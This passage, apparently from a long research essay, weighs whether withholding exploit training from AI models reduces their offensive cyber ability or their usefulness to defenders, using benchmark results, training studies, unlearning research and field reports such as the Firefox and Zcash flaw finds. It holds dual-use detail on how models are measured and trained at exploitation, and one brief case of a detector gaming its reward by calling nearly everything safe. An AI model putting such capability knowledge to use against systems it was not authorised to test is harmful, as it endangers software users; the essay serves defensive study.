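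Anthropic interprets the Firefox result, too, as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but the test can't show this because the model receives the crashes at the start. Besides exploitation, the test measures a kind of triage, since the model has to work out which of many crashes would give an attacker something usable. Opus 5 seems to do this almost as reliably as Mythos 5. This is some evidence that a model can recognise a dangerous flaw without being able to complete the attack, which counts against the claim that good triage needs exploit skill. The evidence is modest because the instructions suggest a crash category to start from and register control is itself a step in exploitation.

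Opus 5 comes closer to Mythos 5 on two benchmarks that Anthropic did not build alone. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, puts challenge functions inside the target program. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the vulnerable version and the patch, so again it doesn't have to find the flaw. It can earn up to 16 flags for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running any code it chooses. Each model made 410 attempts, and in half of them the testing software prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Mythos 5 completed 132 full exploits, Opus 5 completed 99, and Opus 4.8 completed 2.

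A model that gives up easily, or has learned to be reluctant about attacks, would look weak at exploitation whatever its ability. The prompting helps rule this out as the main reason for Opus 5's shortfall. Encouragement raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 flags to 10.14 and Mythos 5's by about a third of a flag, so stopping early explains only a small part of the gap between them. Opus 5 also made real progress in 87% of trials in the Firefox test, so few trials could have been outright refusals.

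ExploitGym, the benchmark with the secret flag, is larger and contains 869 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed it with collaborators including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The model starts with the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 with two hours per attempt, but thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind with six. Mythos 5 apparently made better use of the extra time, which fits the Firefox results, where Opus 5 started well but finished less often. One weakness of these results is that the model that wrote an exploit also decided whether the exploit had used the intended flaw.

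On the tests that count complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 75% as many as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 59% as many on Firefox and 31% as many on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's summary that Opus 5 is "substantially behind" at exploitation fits the OSS-Fuzz result much better than the ExploitBench result.

### Breaking into networks

The gap may disappear in network intrusion. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, with a given starting point in each, and Anthropic reprints its findings. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the full attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10, according to findings AISI shared with Anthropic in June. AISI considers the two models comparable, and ten attempts are too few to rank them.

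"Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences: antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and cryptographically signed network traffic to prevent tampering. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

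AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, and that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview have about the same ability. The test ranges are small, and although they record signs of an intrusion, no defenders respond to them.

Results on CyScenarioBench differ somewhat. The company Irregular built it from analyses of real incidents and keeps the scenarios private. The model has to plan and carry out an operation with many dependent steps, recover from mistakes, and cope with simulated employees and with monitoring that responds to its actions. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, the solve rates were 47.0% for Mythos 5, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 may have an advantage at intrusion that appears only when the network reacts. But nine challenges is a small sample, and Anthropic ran this test itself, whereas AISI is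 independent.

Opus 5's weaker exploit development does not make it harmless. AISI built its ranges around weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An intruder in such a network needs to notice that a password from one machine also works on another, find out what that access allows, and keep track of a long plan. This is close to ordinary system administration, so a model that improves at long tasks in general will probably improve at it too, with or without security training.

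Opus 5 is also weak at exploitation only compared with the Mythos models. Its 52% success rate in the Firefox test means an attacker would need about two attempts for each working exploit, compared with slightly more than one for Mythos 5. That adds little cost for anyone who can run the model repeatedly. The gap in ability matters more for targets that Opus 5 cannot exploit at all, and the OSS-Fuzz hijacks suggest that such targets exist.

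In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous to release generally. Cheng and colleagues explain that they were most concerned about its ability to build exploit primitives and combine them into complete attacks. On ExploitBench, which measures much of this ability, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags out of 16. Opus 5, which had no deliberate security training, caught up on this benchmark within four months, averaging 10.14 in July, although it remained behind on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz.

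### The earlier jump in exploit skill

Mythos Preview is the best reason to doubt that deliberate security training explains the gap. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and reached register control in 29 other attempts. Yet Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to develop exploits.

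Discovery also improved between these two models, but much less. An earlier and larger version of the OSS-Fuzz test ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, slightly more than twice as many, and hijacked ten programs completely. Carlini and colleagues say that the general improvements behind both gains also made the model better at patching.

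A general improvement can raise a model's success at exploitation much more than its success at discovery, because an exploit has more steps that all have to work. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and finding a crash takes two, all equally difficult, and one failed step ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time finds 49% of the crashes but completes only about 3% of the exploits. At 95% per step, it finds 90% and completes about 60%. At 99%, it finds 98% and completes about 90%. The numbers are invented, and real attempts allow for retries, but they show how a small difference in reliability can make little difference in a test of discovery and a large one in a test of exploitation. Going from 95% to 99% produces about the same gap in exploits as between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Firefox, even though the models in this example don't differ in what they practised.

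### What Anthropic discloses about training

The comparison can reveal an effect of security training only if Mythos 5 had some. Anthropic describes the model's training only in general terms: it used text from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, then trained the model further to be a helpful assistant with the intended values. Anthropic doesn't say there or in the chapter on cyber tests whether it trained the model on security tasks.

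If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on such tasks, that may explain some of the gap. Otherwise, neither model had the training, and the gap must have another cause. This second case is a serious possibility given the statement about Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 is its successor. However, "not explicitly trained to have these capabilities" is a narrower claim than "not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks". It could be true of a model that had practised on, say, security puzzles that don't reward exploits in real software.

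Opus 4.8 cannot serve as the trained model in this comparison either. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both it and Opus 5, though Anthropic's chapter on the cyber tests of Opus 4.8 does not mention this. Sonnet 5 is a clearer case, because Anthropic describes its training in the same words as that of Opus 5. The table compares the five models. Its Firefox figure for Mythos Preview comes from a later run than the one that produced 181 exploits.

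| Model | Deliberate security training | OSS-Fuzz: crash or better | OSS-Fuzz: hijacks | Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 trials | ExploitBench: average flags out of 16, with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | None, according to Anthropic | 54.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Opus 4.8 | None, according to Quartz | 61.5% (or 38.5%) | 0 | 22 | 5.56 |
| Opus 5 | None, according to Anthropic | 79.4% | 4 | 131 | 10.14 |
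| Mythos Preview | Not explicitly for these skills, according to Anthropic | 76.7% | 12 | 177 | 9.90 |
| Mythos 5 | Not stated | 80.0% | 13 | 221 | 10.80 |

Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 had deliberate security training, yet Sonnet 5 produced no working Firefox exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. That difference is larger than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Something other than deliberate security training must therefore have a very large effect on exploit skill, and general ability is the obvious candidate. Leaving out the training did not keep exploit skill low as models improved. It may still have kept it lower than it would have been with the training, but these figures are not enough to confirm or rule that out.

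General ability may not be the whole explanation. On many of its other tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and sometimes ahead. It rates the two models as similar at AI research and development, and they performed about equally on automated tests of chemistry and biology. If Opus 5 is as capable as Mythos 5 at most things but worse at exploitation, it seems to lack something specific to exploitation. However, Anthropic does not consider the models equal overall, and SecurityWeek describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Long exploits are also the kind of task on which a slightly less reliable model would fall behind. The comparison makes a specific effect of training more plausible than the Firefox numbers alone do, but it probably shouldn't persuade a reader who already doubted that effect.

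If training explained the entire gap between the models, it multiplied the number of complete exploits by about 1.3 on ExploitBench, 1.7 on Firefox and 3.3 on OSS-Fuzz. These figures are rough upper limits on its effect. In the illustrative formula for usable attacks, training did net harm if it raised e, the share of flaws that attackers can exploit, by more than a factor of about 1.5. The ExploitBench figure is below that threshold and the other two are above it. The tests are a poor guide to e because attackers choose their own targets, but they don't support the idea that leaving out the training reduces exploit skill by a factor of ten.

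Anthropic says it left out all deliberate security training for Opus 5, so even a proven effect of training could not be attributed to exploit training in particular. Opus 5 also can't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to find and fix flaws but omitted rewards for working exploits. Such a model might be better than Opus 5 at defence, but it might also be better at exploitation, because practice at finding memory flaws teaches much of what an attacker needs to know. Most people who propose leaving out exploit training have this intermediate policy in mind, and none of the five models is known to have been trained this way.

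### How much the discovery score measures

One finding does not depend on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a model with no deliberate security training triggered memory crashes in nearly four fifths of the OSS-Fuzz targets without any hint about the flaws. This is direct evidence against the claim that a model needs exploit training to find flaws, since training that rewards exploits is part of the security training this model did not receive.

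However, the score covers only part of discovery. Every target was an entry point that Anthropic selected because it had known crashing inputs. A defender searching new code does not know whether there is anything to find, and much of the skill lies in deciding where to look and when to stop. The test also counts only memory errors, so it does not measure how well models find logic flaws.

Every crash earns the same 0.2, whether the flaw behind it is serious or trivial, and an automatic checker confirms each one. A model is therefore not penalized for wrongly suspecting many flaws, although reading reports of them would waste a lot of a maintainer's time. The OSS-Fuzz score doesn't measure the advantages Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview had, which were fewer false positives and better judgements of severity. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly tied on this score, but their reports could still differ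 in usefulness.

The tie may also be a ceiling effect. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80%, which could mean that they are about equally good at finding crashes, or that the remaining targets are too hard for any of them and the rest are easy for all three. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws, from the card for Opus 5 because it considered the benchmark saturated. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% on CyberGym, so a test can evidently stop separating the best models well before they reach 100%.

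The CyberGym results are the only hint that leaving out security training could make a model less useful for defense. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of the tasks, compared with 65.2% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. It also produced a crash of any kind in 65.4% of tasks, compared with 79.3% for Sonnet 4.6. New models rarely do worse than the ones they replace, and the missing training is a possible reason for the drop. But on OSS-Fuzz, Sonnet 5 produced a crash or better on 54.5% of targets, compared with 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6, although the older model ran with older supporting software. And if Opus 4.8 also had no deliberate security training, as Quartz reports, its high score shows that a model can do well on CyberGym without it. The drop is therefore weak evidence that leaving out the training harms vulnerability discovery.

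Nearly all of these results come from the company that sells the models. It designed the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests and ran the others, and it had an interest in showing that a model for general release was less dangerous than one it restricted. However, it published strong exploit scores for Opus 5, which suggests that it was not hiding them, and automatic graders leave less room for favourable judgement than human ones. The company's statement about training is harder to check than its scores, because outsiders can run a released model on a benchmark but cannot inspect the tasks it was trained on. They also cannot tell from the word "deliberately" how many security problems were among its ordinary coding exercises. Only AISI's range results are independent, and they are also the results in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look most alike.

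The gap in Anthropic's own tests persisted with the next Mythos model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans its business customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. It could have built this purely defensive product on Opus 5, whose discovery score was almost as high as that of Mythos 5. The choice suggests that Anthropic expects the stronger model to be noticeably better at finding or fixing flaws in practice, though that advantage could come entirely from better general programming ability rather than skill at exploits.

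## Training experiments: what practice at exploitation adds to finding and fixing flaws

Training experiments test the effect of security training more directly, by measuring one model's skills before and after a known change to its training. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Some taught models to attack, and others taught them only to detect or repair flaws. None of these studies isolates the effect of exploit training on defensive work, so their evidence on the main question is indirect.

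### Practice at attacking

People who solve capture-the-flag puzzles often publish write-ups of their solutions. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), from Monash University and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, used language models to turn such write-ups into step-by-step records of imagined hacking sessions, without running any of the programs. The researchers then trained open-weight models to imitate these records. Scores rose by up to 11.4 percentage points across three sets of puzzles. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of the puzzles in a set written for high-school students, but only 13.5% and 17.5% in the other two.

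*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used real sessions. Two stronger models attempted the puzzles, and the researchers kept only the attempts that captured the flag, which left 486 records from 274 puzzles. Fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on these records raised scores on the same three tests by up to 9.9 points. *Cyber-Zero* had needed 9,464 records for a slightly larger gain, so a model can learn a lot from a small number of verified successes. Despite the paper's title, its tests count captured flags and do not measure whether a model can find flaws in ordinary software, judge their severity or fix them.

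*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to how a developer might train a model to write exploits. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write exploits for published flaws. Its score on remote code execution rose from 6.58 to 9.38, but it did not improve on path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. Exploit training may not help with patching if it transfers this poorly between kinds of exploit, though a larger model might generalise better.

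Reinforcement learning also improves attack skill. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, with rewards for success and, in some versions, for speed or low cost. The model succeeded within 20 rounds in 76.0% of tests after imitating examples, and in 87% to 90% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. With further training, it kept doing well on its practice machines but got worse on new ones. This study, too, measured only attack skill.

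*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes training a model on both attack and defence. The researchers ran about 1,000 test cases against a vulnerable application, confirmed which attacks worked, and turned each one into a pair of lessons, one in attack and one in defence. The defensive lesson might be how to detect the attack or how to fix the code. Because the model learned from both kinds of lesson, its results cannot show whether the attack lessons helped it defend. Training a model on the defensive lessons alone would be one way to build the "defensive-only agents" that Zhuo and colleagues propose.

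### Training only to detect or repair

Models can improve at detecting vulnerabilities without practicing exploitation. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a small model trained for detection by imitating the reasoning of two larger models, which the researchers had filtered and corrected. They report that the small model beat the best commercial models of the time at detection. This counts against the idea that good detection requires exploit training, but the researchers did not train a matching model with exploit practice, which might have done better.

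High detection scores can also be misleading. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to label code as vulnerable or safe and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. When the safe examples were unrelated code, the model scored 83.65%. When they were patched versions of the vulnerable examples, a model trained on such pairs scored only 66.06%. A model that labeled everything vulnerable would score about 67% on a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched examples. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned what vulnerable code tends to look like, but it could hardly tell whether a particular flaw was still there, which a maintainer needs to know when reviewing a patch.

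*Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) raises a similar concern in its title. It examines 15 detectors, made by fine-tuning three models on each of five datasets, and includes newer flaws that the models could not have memorised.

Reinforcement learning for detection can also fail when a model is rewarded only for giving the right verdict on each piece of code. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a model trained this way learned to call nearly everything safe, so its performance dropped sharply. Rewards that also checked its explanation of the flaw's cause worked better, because an explanation is harder to guess than a verdict.

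Running the code is a stronger check. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a model solves a CyberGym task only if its input crashes the vulnerable version of a program and leaves the patched version running, so it cannot pass by recognising code that merely looks dangerous. A model that practises this way learns the distinction that Qwen3-8B failed to learn, and the practice requires only a proof of concept.

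Models can be trained to repair vulnerabilities without even triggering a crash. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) teaches repair through reinforcement learning and computes the reward without running the program. Patches earn credit for having the same meaning as a known good patch, even if the code is written differently. This makes training practical when programs are hard to build and run, but the reward cannot catch a patch that looks right but fails.

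Exploits could make that reward stricter. Heldt and colleagues found that other exploits often still worked after a defender had stopped the original one, so a developer could reward a patch only if it withstood several exploits. The model being trained would write the patches, and the exploits could come from people or a separate model. Much of the benefit for patching may come from training a model against exploits in this way rather than from training it to write them.

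### Brumley's curriculum and the crash stage

Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, describes how he would train models to find and exploit flaws. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the makers of ExploitBench, and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd. He says he has supplied some partner companies with up to 10,000 reinforcement learning environments a month, so he knows this kind of training unusually well and has a commercial interest in it.

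His curriculum has two axes. One is the difficulty of the target, from toy programs through puzzles and ordinary open-source software to hardened systems. The other is the depth of exploitation, from locating a flaw, to causing a crash, to reading and writing memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. A model can advance along either axis separately. Crashing a hardened browser takes different skills from taking full control of a toy program.

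A developer who wants to train a model to find flaws without training it to exploit them could therefore keep making the targets harder but give no extra reward for going beyond a crash. In the simplest version, every crash earns the same reward, and Brumley points out that the model can then keep finding the easiest flaw in each program and never learn to look for the others. Telling the model which flaw to find prevents this but removes most of the search, which is the skill the training was meant to teach.

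His solution is to have the model audit the whole program. The model may submit many inputs, and the grader runs each one and groups crashes that seem to have the same cause, so that duplicates do not count as new discoveries. The reward depends on recall, the share of the program's known flaws that the model found, and precision, the share of its submissions that were valid. Suppose a program has ten known flaws and a model submits eight inputs. If six each reveal a different known flaw and the other two are invalid, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Any valid flaw that was not already on the list of known flaws is added to it. Brumley considers this essential because even carefully built test programs contain flaws their designers did not intend. He reports that this was true of half the challenges in a major American government hacking contest.

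All of this works at the crash stage, where the model doesn't have to produce a working exploit. Training at this stage rewards broad searching and penalizes false reports, both of which matter to defenders. It doesn't teach severity, because a harmless crash earns the same reward as a dangerous one. Rewarding the model for getting further from a crash toward a working exploit would give it feedback on which flaws can be exploited, and this is the most plausible way for exploit training to improve triage. A developer could also teach severity from expert ratings, but those are expensive and sometimes wrong.

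Brumley's ExploitBench results suggest that skill at the crash stage does not automatically bring skill at the later steps of exploitation. Gemini, from Google, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each triggered about half of the 41 flaws but never achieved code execution. Mythos triggered 39 flaws and achieved code execution on 30. GPT-5.5 also triggered 39, but accounts of its exploit skill conflict. The talk gives a code-execution rate of 68%, while Brumley's own article from May reports success on only two flaws. Even without GPT-5.5, the results show that models can trigger many flaws without being able to exploit any of them. They do not show whether heavy training at the crash stage would enable Gemini or Kimi to complete the later steps.

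Some developers already train models at this stage. *Mastermind* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the strategies that a model proposes for CyberGym tasks, while a separate model with fixed parameters carries them out. The training gives partial credit for milestones on the way to a crash. The Chinese company Xiaomi included cybersecurity in the reinforcement learning for its MiMo-V2.6 models, rewarding them for reproducing a specified bug up to the crash. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports steady gains on the company's own cyber benchmark during training. Over the same period, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi trained on code, general office work, visual tasks and security together, so nobody can tell how much of the cyber gain came from the security tasks.

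### The attempt to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7

Removing a skill from a model can also show which other abilities depend on it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a week after announcing restricted access to Mythos Preview, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities (statement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). "Differentially" presumably means reducing cyber skill more than other skills. ITPro took this to mean that the company had actively toned the model down, but Anthropic claimed only to have experimented and did not say in the statement what it tried or whether it worked.

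The published scores show almost no reduction. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's review of the system card, reports that Opus 4.7 solved 96% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the same as Opus 4.6. On CyberGym it scored 73%, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6, a difference small enough to be chance. On the Firefox test, full exploits rose from 0.8% of trials to 1.2%, one more success in 250, and partial success rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. Anthropic later gave a lower figure of 35.2% for trials in which Opus 4.7 got at least partway, but that is still a clear improvement.

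The efforts may have slowed growth without reversing it. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and some of that improvement would normally show up on CyberGym. But the ability to reproduce known flaws, which is useful to defenders, stayed level, while the first steps of exploitation became more reliable. If the efforts caused this, their effect was the opposite of what a developer hoping to separate the two skills would want.

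Opus 4.8, the next model, produced full Firefox exploits at a much higher rate than Opus 4.7. This could mean that Anthropic had stopped trying to reduce the skill or that general progress had outweighed the attempt. On OSS-Fuzz, however, Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal, and Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets while Opus 4.8 never did. To measure the effect of Anthropic's efforts, outsiders would need scores for a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. These tests also do not measure triage or patching, where any harm to defenders would appear.

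### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the huge body of text it first learns from. The best evidence that the effect can last comes from research outside the security field. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous scientific knowledge out of the data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens, or pieces of text. The filtered model resisted this retraining much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

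Security knowledge is probably harder to isolate. A manual on safe programming has to explain what goes wrong in unsafe code, and a bug report may contain both the cause of a flaw and a way to trigger it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that discarding whole documents can remove a lot of good material with the bad, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *DETER* (2026) argues that deeper filtering removes more of both the unwanted skill and the skills a developer wants to keep. It proposes interrupting pretraining at regular intervals for a few steps that suppress the unwanted skill, then continuing on the ordinary data so that the model can keep or recover everything else.

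Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar (2026) asks whether current methods remove the knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it in response to ordinary prompts. If the knowledge is only hidden, someone with access to the model's parameters may be able to recover it.

The usual test of cyber unlearning is part of a multiple-choice benchmark called WMDP, where a low score is supposed to show that the model has lost dangerous knowledge. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the researchers read a sample of 128 questions and judged 20 harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, scored 58% before unlearning. Ideal unlearning would reduce it to guessing, or 25%, on the 108 dangerous questions and leave it at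 58% on the other 20, for an overall score of about 30%. A method that lowered the overall score to 25% would look better on the benchmark, although it would have erased knowledge that system administrators need.

Unlearning can also damage general computing knowledge. *AGT^AO* (2026) compared several methods on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. One existing method cut the model's score on a computer science test from about 50 to 15.0, while the paper's own method kept it at 51.0, so ordinary knowledge can survive, at least as measured by a test. But one of the facts the paper counts as dangerous is that a long enough password prevents Windows from creating a weak, outdated type of password record. An administrator could use that fact to set a password policy. A model might keep its full computer science score and still lose facts like this one, which would mainly hurt people doing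 security work.

These tests measure factual knowledge, which is only a small part of exploit development. A model might fail them and still work out an attack from the source code, or pass them and be unable to complete any attack. The results give developers reason to worry about removing security knowledge wholesale, but they provide little evidence about withholding rewards for exploits, which leaves the model's knowledge in place.

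### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would train copies of one base model in three ways, using the same amount of computing power for each:

- **Coding version:** ordinary programming tasks only.
- **Crash version:** the same programming tasks, plus finding and repairing flaws, with discovery rewards that stop at a confirmed crash.
- **Exploit version:** the same mixture as the crash version, except that some discovery tasks also reward control of memory and working exploits.

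Comparing the crash and exploit versions would show the effect of exploit training. Including the coding version would show whether security training matters at all once a model is good at programming. Full exploits take longer to attempt, so the exploit version would practise on fewer programs. The comparison would still be fair, because a developer with a fixed budget faces the same choice.

The researchers would then run the same tests on all three, using software that none had seen. For discovery, they could use Brumley's audit, with some logic flaws added so the score doesn't depend only on crashes. For patching, they would check that the program still worked and that the patch blocked several hidden exploits written by other people. The skills need separate scores because success rates can differ between them. On the 80 flaws in *SEC-bench* (2025), the best result was 18.0% for writing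 a proof of concept and 34.0% for patching.

Triage should have two tests. In one, each version would rank reports by severity after only reading the code, and in the other it could also run programs and try to exploit the flaws. Experts would supply the correct ranking. If the version trained in exploitation did better only when it could try exploits, defenders could get the benefit by using a separate, restricted model to test their most worrying reports. If it also did better from reading alone, practice at exploitation would have improved its judgement, and leaving out that training would make the model worse at triage for every defender who used it.

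The tests would have to be large. When success rates are near 50%, each version needs roughly 3.9/*d*² tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d*. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 tasks per version, while 80 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. Giving every version the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run and decide in advance when to stop it. In the Linux study, the model with the simplest reward fell from 88% at its best to 83% at the end of training, so the choice of stopping point alone could produce a difference as large as the one the tests are meant to detect.

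A large AI company could afford this experiment. Xiaomi spent about $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for the smaller of its two main MiMo-V2.6 models, which has 310 billion parameters. At that price, three runs of each version would cost about $8 million. A much smaller model would be cheaper to train, but it might be too weak to build exploits, and then it would learn almost nothing from the exploit rewards.

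Finally, the researchers would test all three versions on exploitation itself. If a version was better at triage or patching, this test would show how much more it could also help attackers.

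## Field reports: what defenders achieved with models weak at exploitation

Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox over two weeks in January 2026, but it almost never managed to turn them into working exploits. Anthropic and Mozilla have both described the search, so it is one of the better documented cases of a model helping defenders despite being weak at exploitation.

### Two weeks with Firefox

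The search began as an attempt to build a harder benchmark. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had nearly solved CyberGym, so Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage of them, but its training data may have described some, so the researchers moved to the current version, where any flaw the model found would be new. They started with the JavaScript engine because it runs untrusted code from web pages and they could study it separately from the rest of the browser.

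Within twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three researchers confirmed it and sent Mozilla a report with a patch the model had written. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without first checking by hand whether each crash mattered for security. The search eventually covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports.

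Mozilla classed 22 of the reported bugs as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity, seven moderate and one low (The Hacker News, 2026). The 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, some of the less serious findings were assertion failures, in which a program's own internal checks stop it, and fuzzing often finds those too. But the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

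All the reports described real faults, but only one in five described a vulnerability, and Mozilla's engineers had to decide which ones did.

The automatic checker was still essential to the search. Ben Asher and colleagues call such a tool a "task verifier" and say that Claude works best with one because it lets the model keep testing and revising its guesses. They recommend two verifiers for patches, one that tests whether the original bug still occurs and another that runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. The Firefox work provides little evidence of how good the model's patches were, because Mozilla wrote its own.

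The Firefox team said it trusted the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. A minimal test case contains only what is needed to trigger the bug, so an engineer can reproduce it quickly and see its cause. Mozilla's engineers began to land fixes within hours. None of the three items is a working exploit, and Mozilla didn't need one to set priorities either. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company rates severity from crash symptoms and generally doesn't build exploits.

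### Other software and other models

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had already found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They gave it a virtual machine with the latest source code, ordinary tools, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no instructions for using these tools and did not build a special harness (software that directs a model's work). They looked for memory flaws because these are easy to confirm from crashes and with AddressSanitizer. The model removed duplicates and ranked the crashes. People then checked each flaw, and Anthropic's researchers wrote the first patches by hand.

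In two of their examples, the model found the flaw by understanding what the program was supposed to do. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then read the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it noticed that the code assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but the model understood the compression method well enough to construct an exception. A test suite could run every line and every branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw. In both cases, a crash was enough to prove the model right.

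These were memory flaws, which suit automatic checking, unlike the flaw Taylor Hornby found in the cryptocurrency Zcash. Zcash lets people make payments without revealing the amounts, and its Orchard system relies on mathematical proofs that each hidden transaction is valid. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that one of the checks accepted false inputs, so an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins without anyone noticing. The flaw had been there since May 2022, and many expert cryptographers had missed it. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been released the day before, and Zcash's developers fixed it within days.

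It is hard to say how much the model contributed. Hornby is an experienced security engineer who knows Zcash well, had worked on the project since April, and used a harness and prompts he had built. The timing suggests the new model helped, but he had also directed it to exactly the right part of the code.

Opus 4.8 rarely completed an exploit in the Firefox test, but it helped Hornby write a complete exploit for the Zcash flaw, which he ran on a private test network. Someone attacking a browser has to turn a memory error into control of the program. With the Zcash flaw, most of the work was probably done once Hornby understood which false inputs the check accepted. A low score on browser exploits is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help attack other kinds of software.

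Other defenders have built workflows that can use any sufficiently capable model. The security engineer Niels Provos describes one on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. A coordinating agent reads a running journal of the investigation, but never the target's code, and selects which specialised agent should work next. These agents look for possible flaws by reading code, then must confirm them by running it, first on a single function, then on several components together, and on a complete system only if necessary.

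Provos reports previously unknown flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. One run with GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose parameters are public, found a memory flaw that had been in a library for eighteen years. An investigation cost about $150 with Opus 4.6 and about $30 with the smaller Sonnet 4.6. GLM 5.1 used more than twice as much text but cost about the same as Sonnet. There is a lower limit, though, since a much smaller model that Provos tried could not run the workflow at all.

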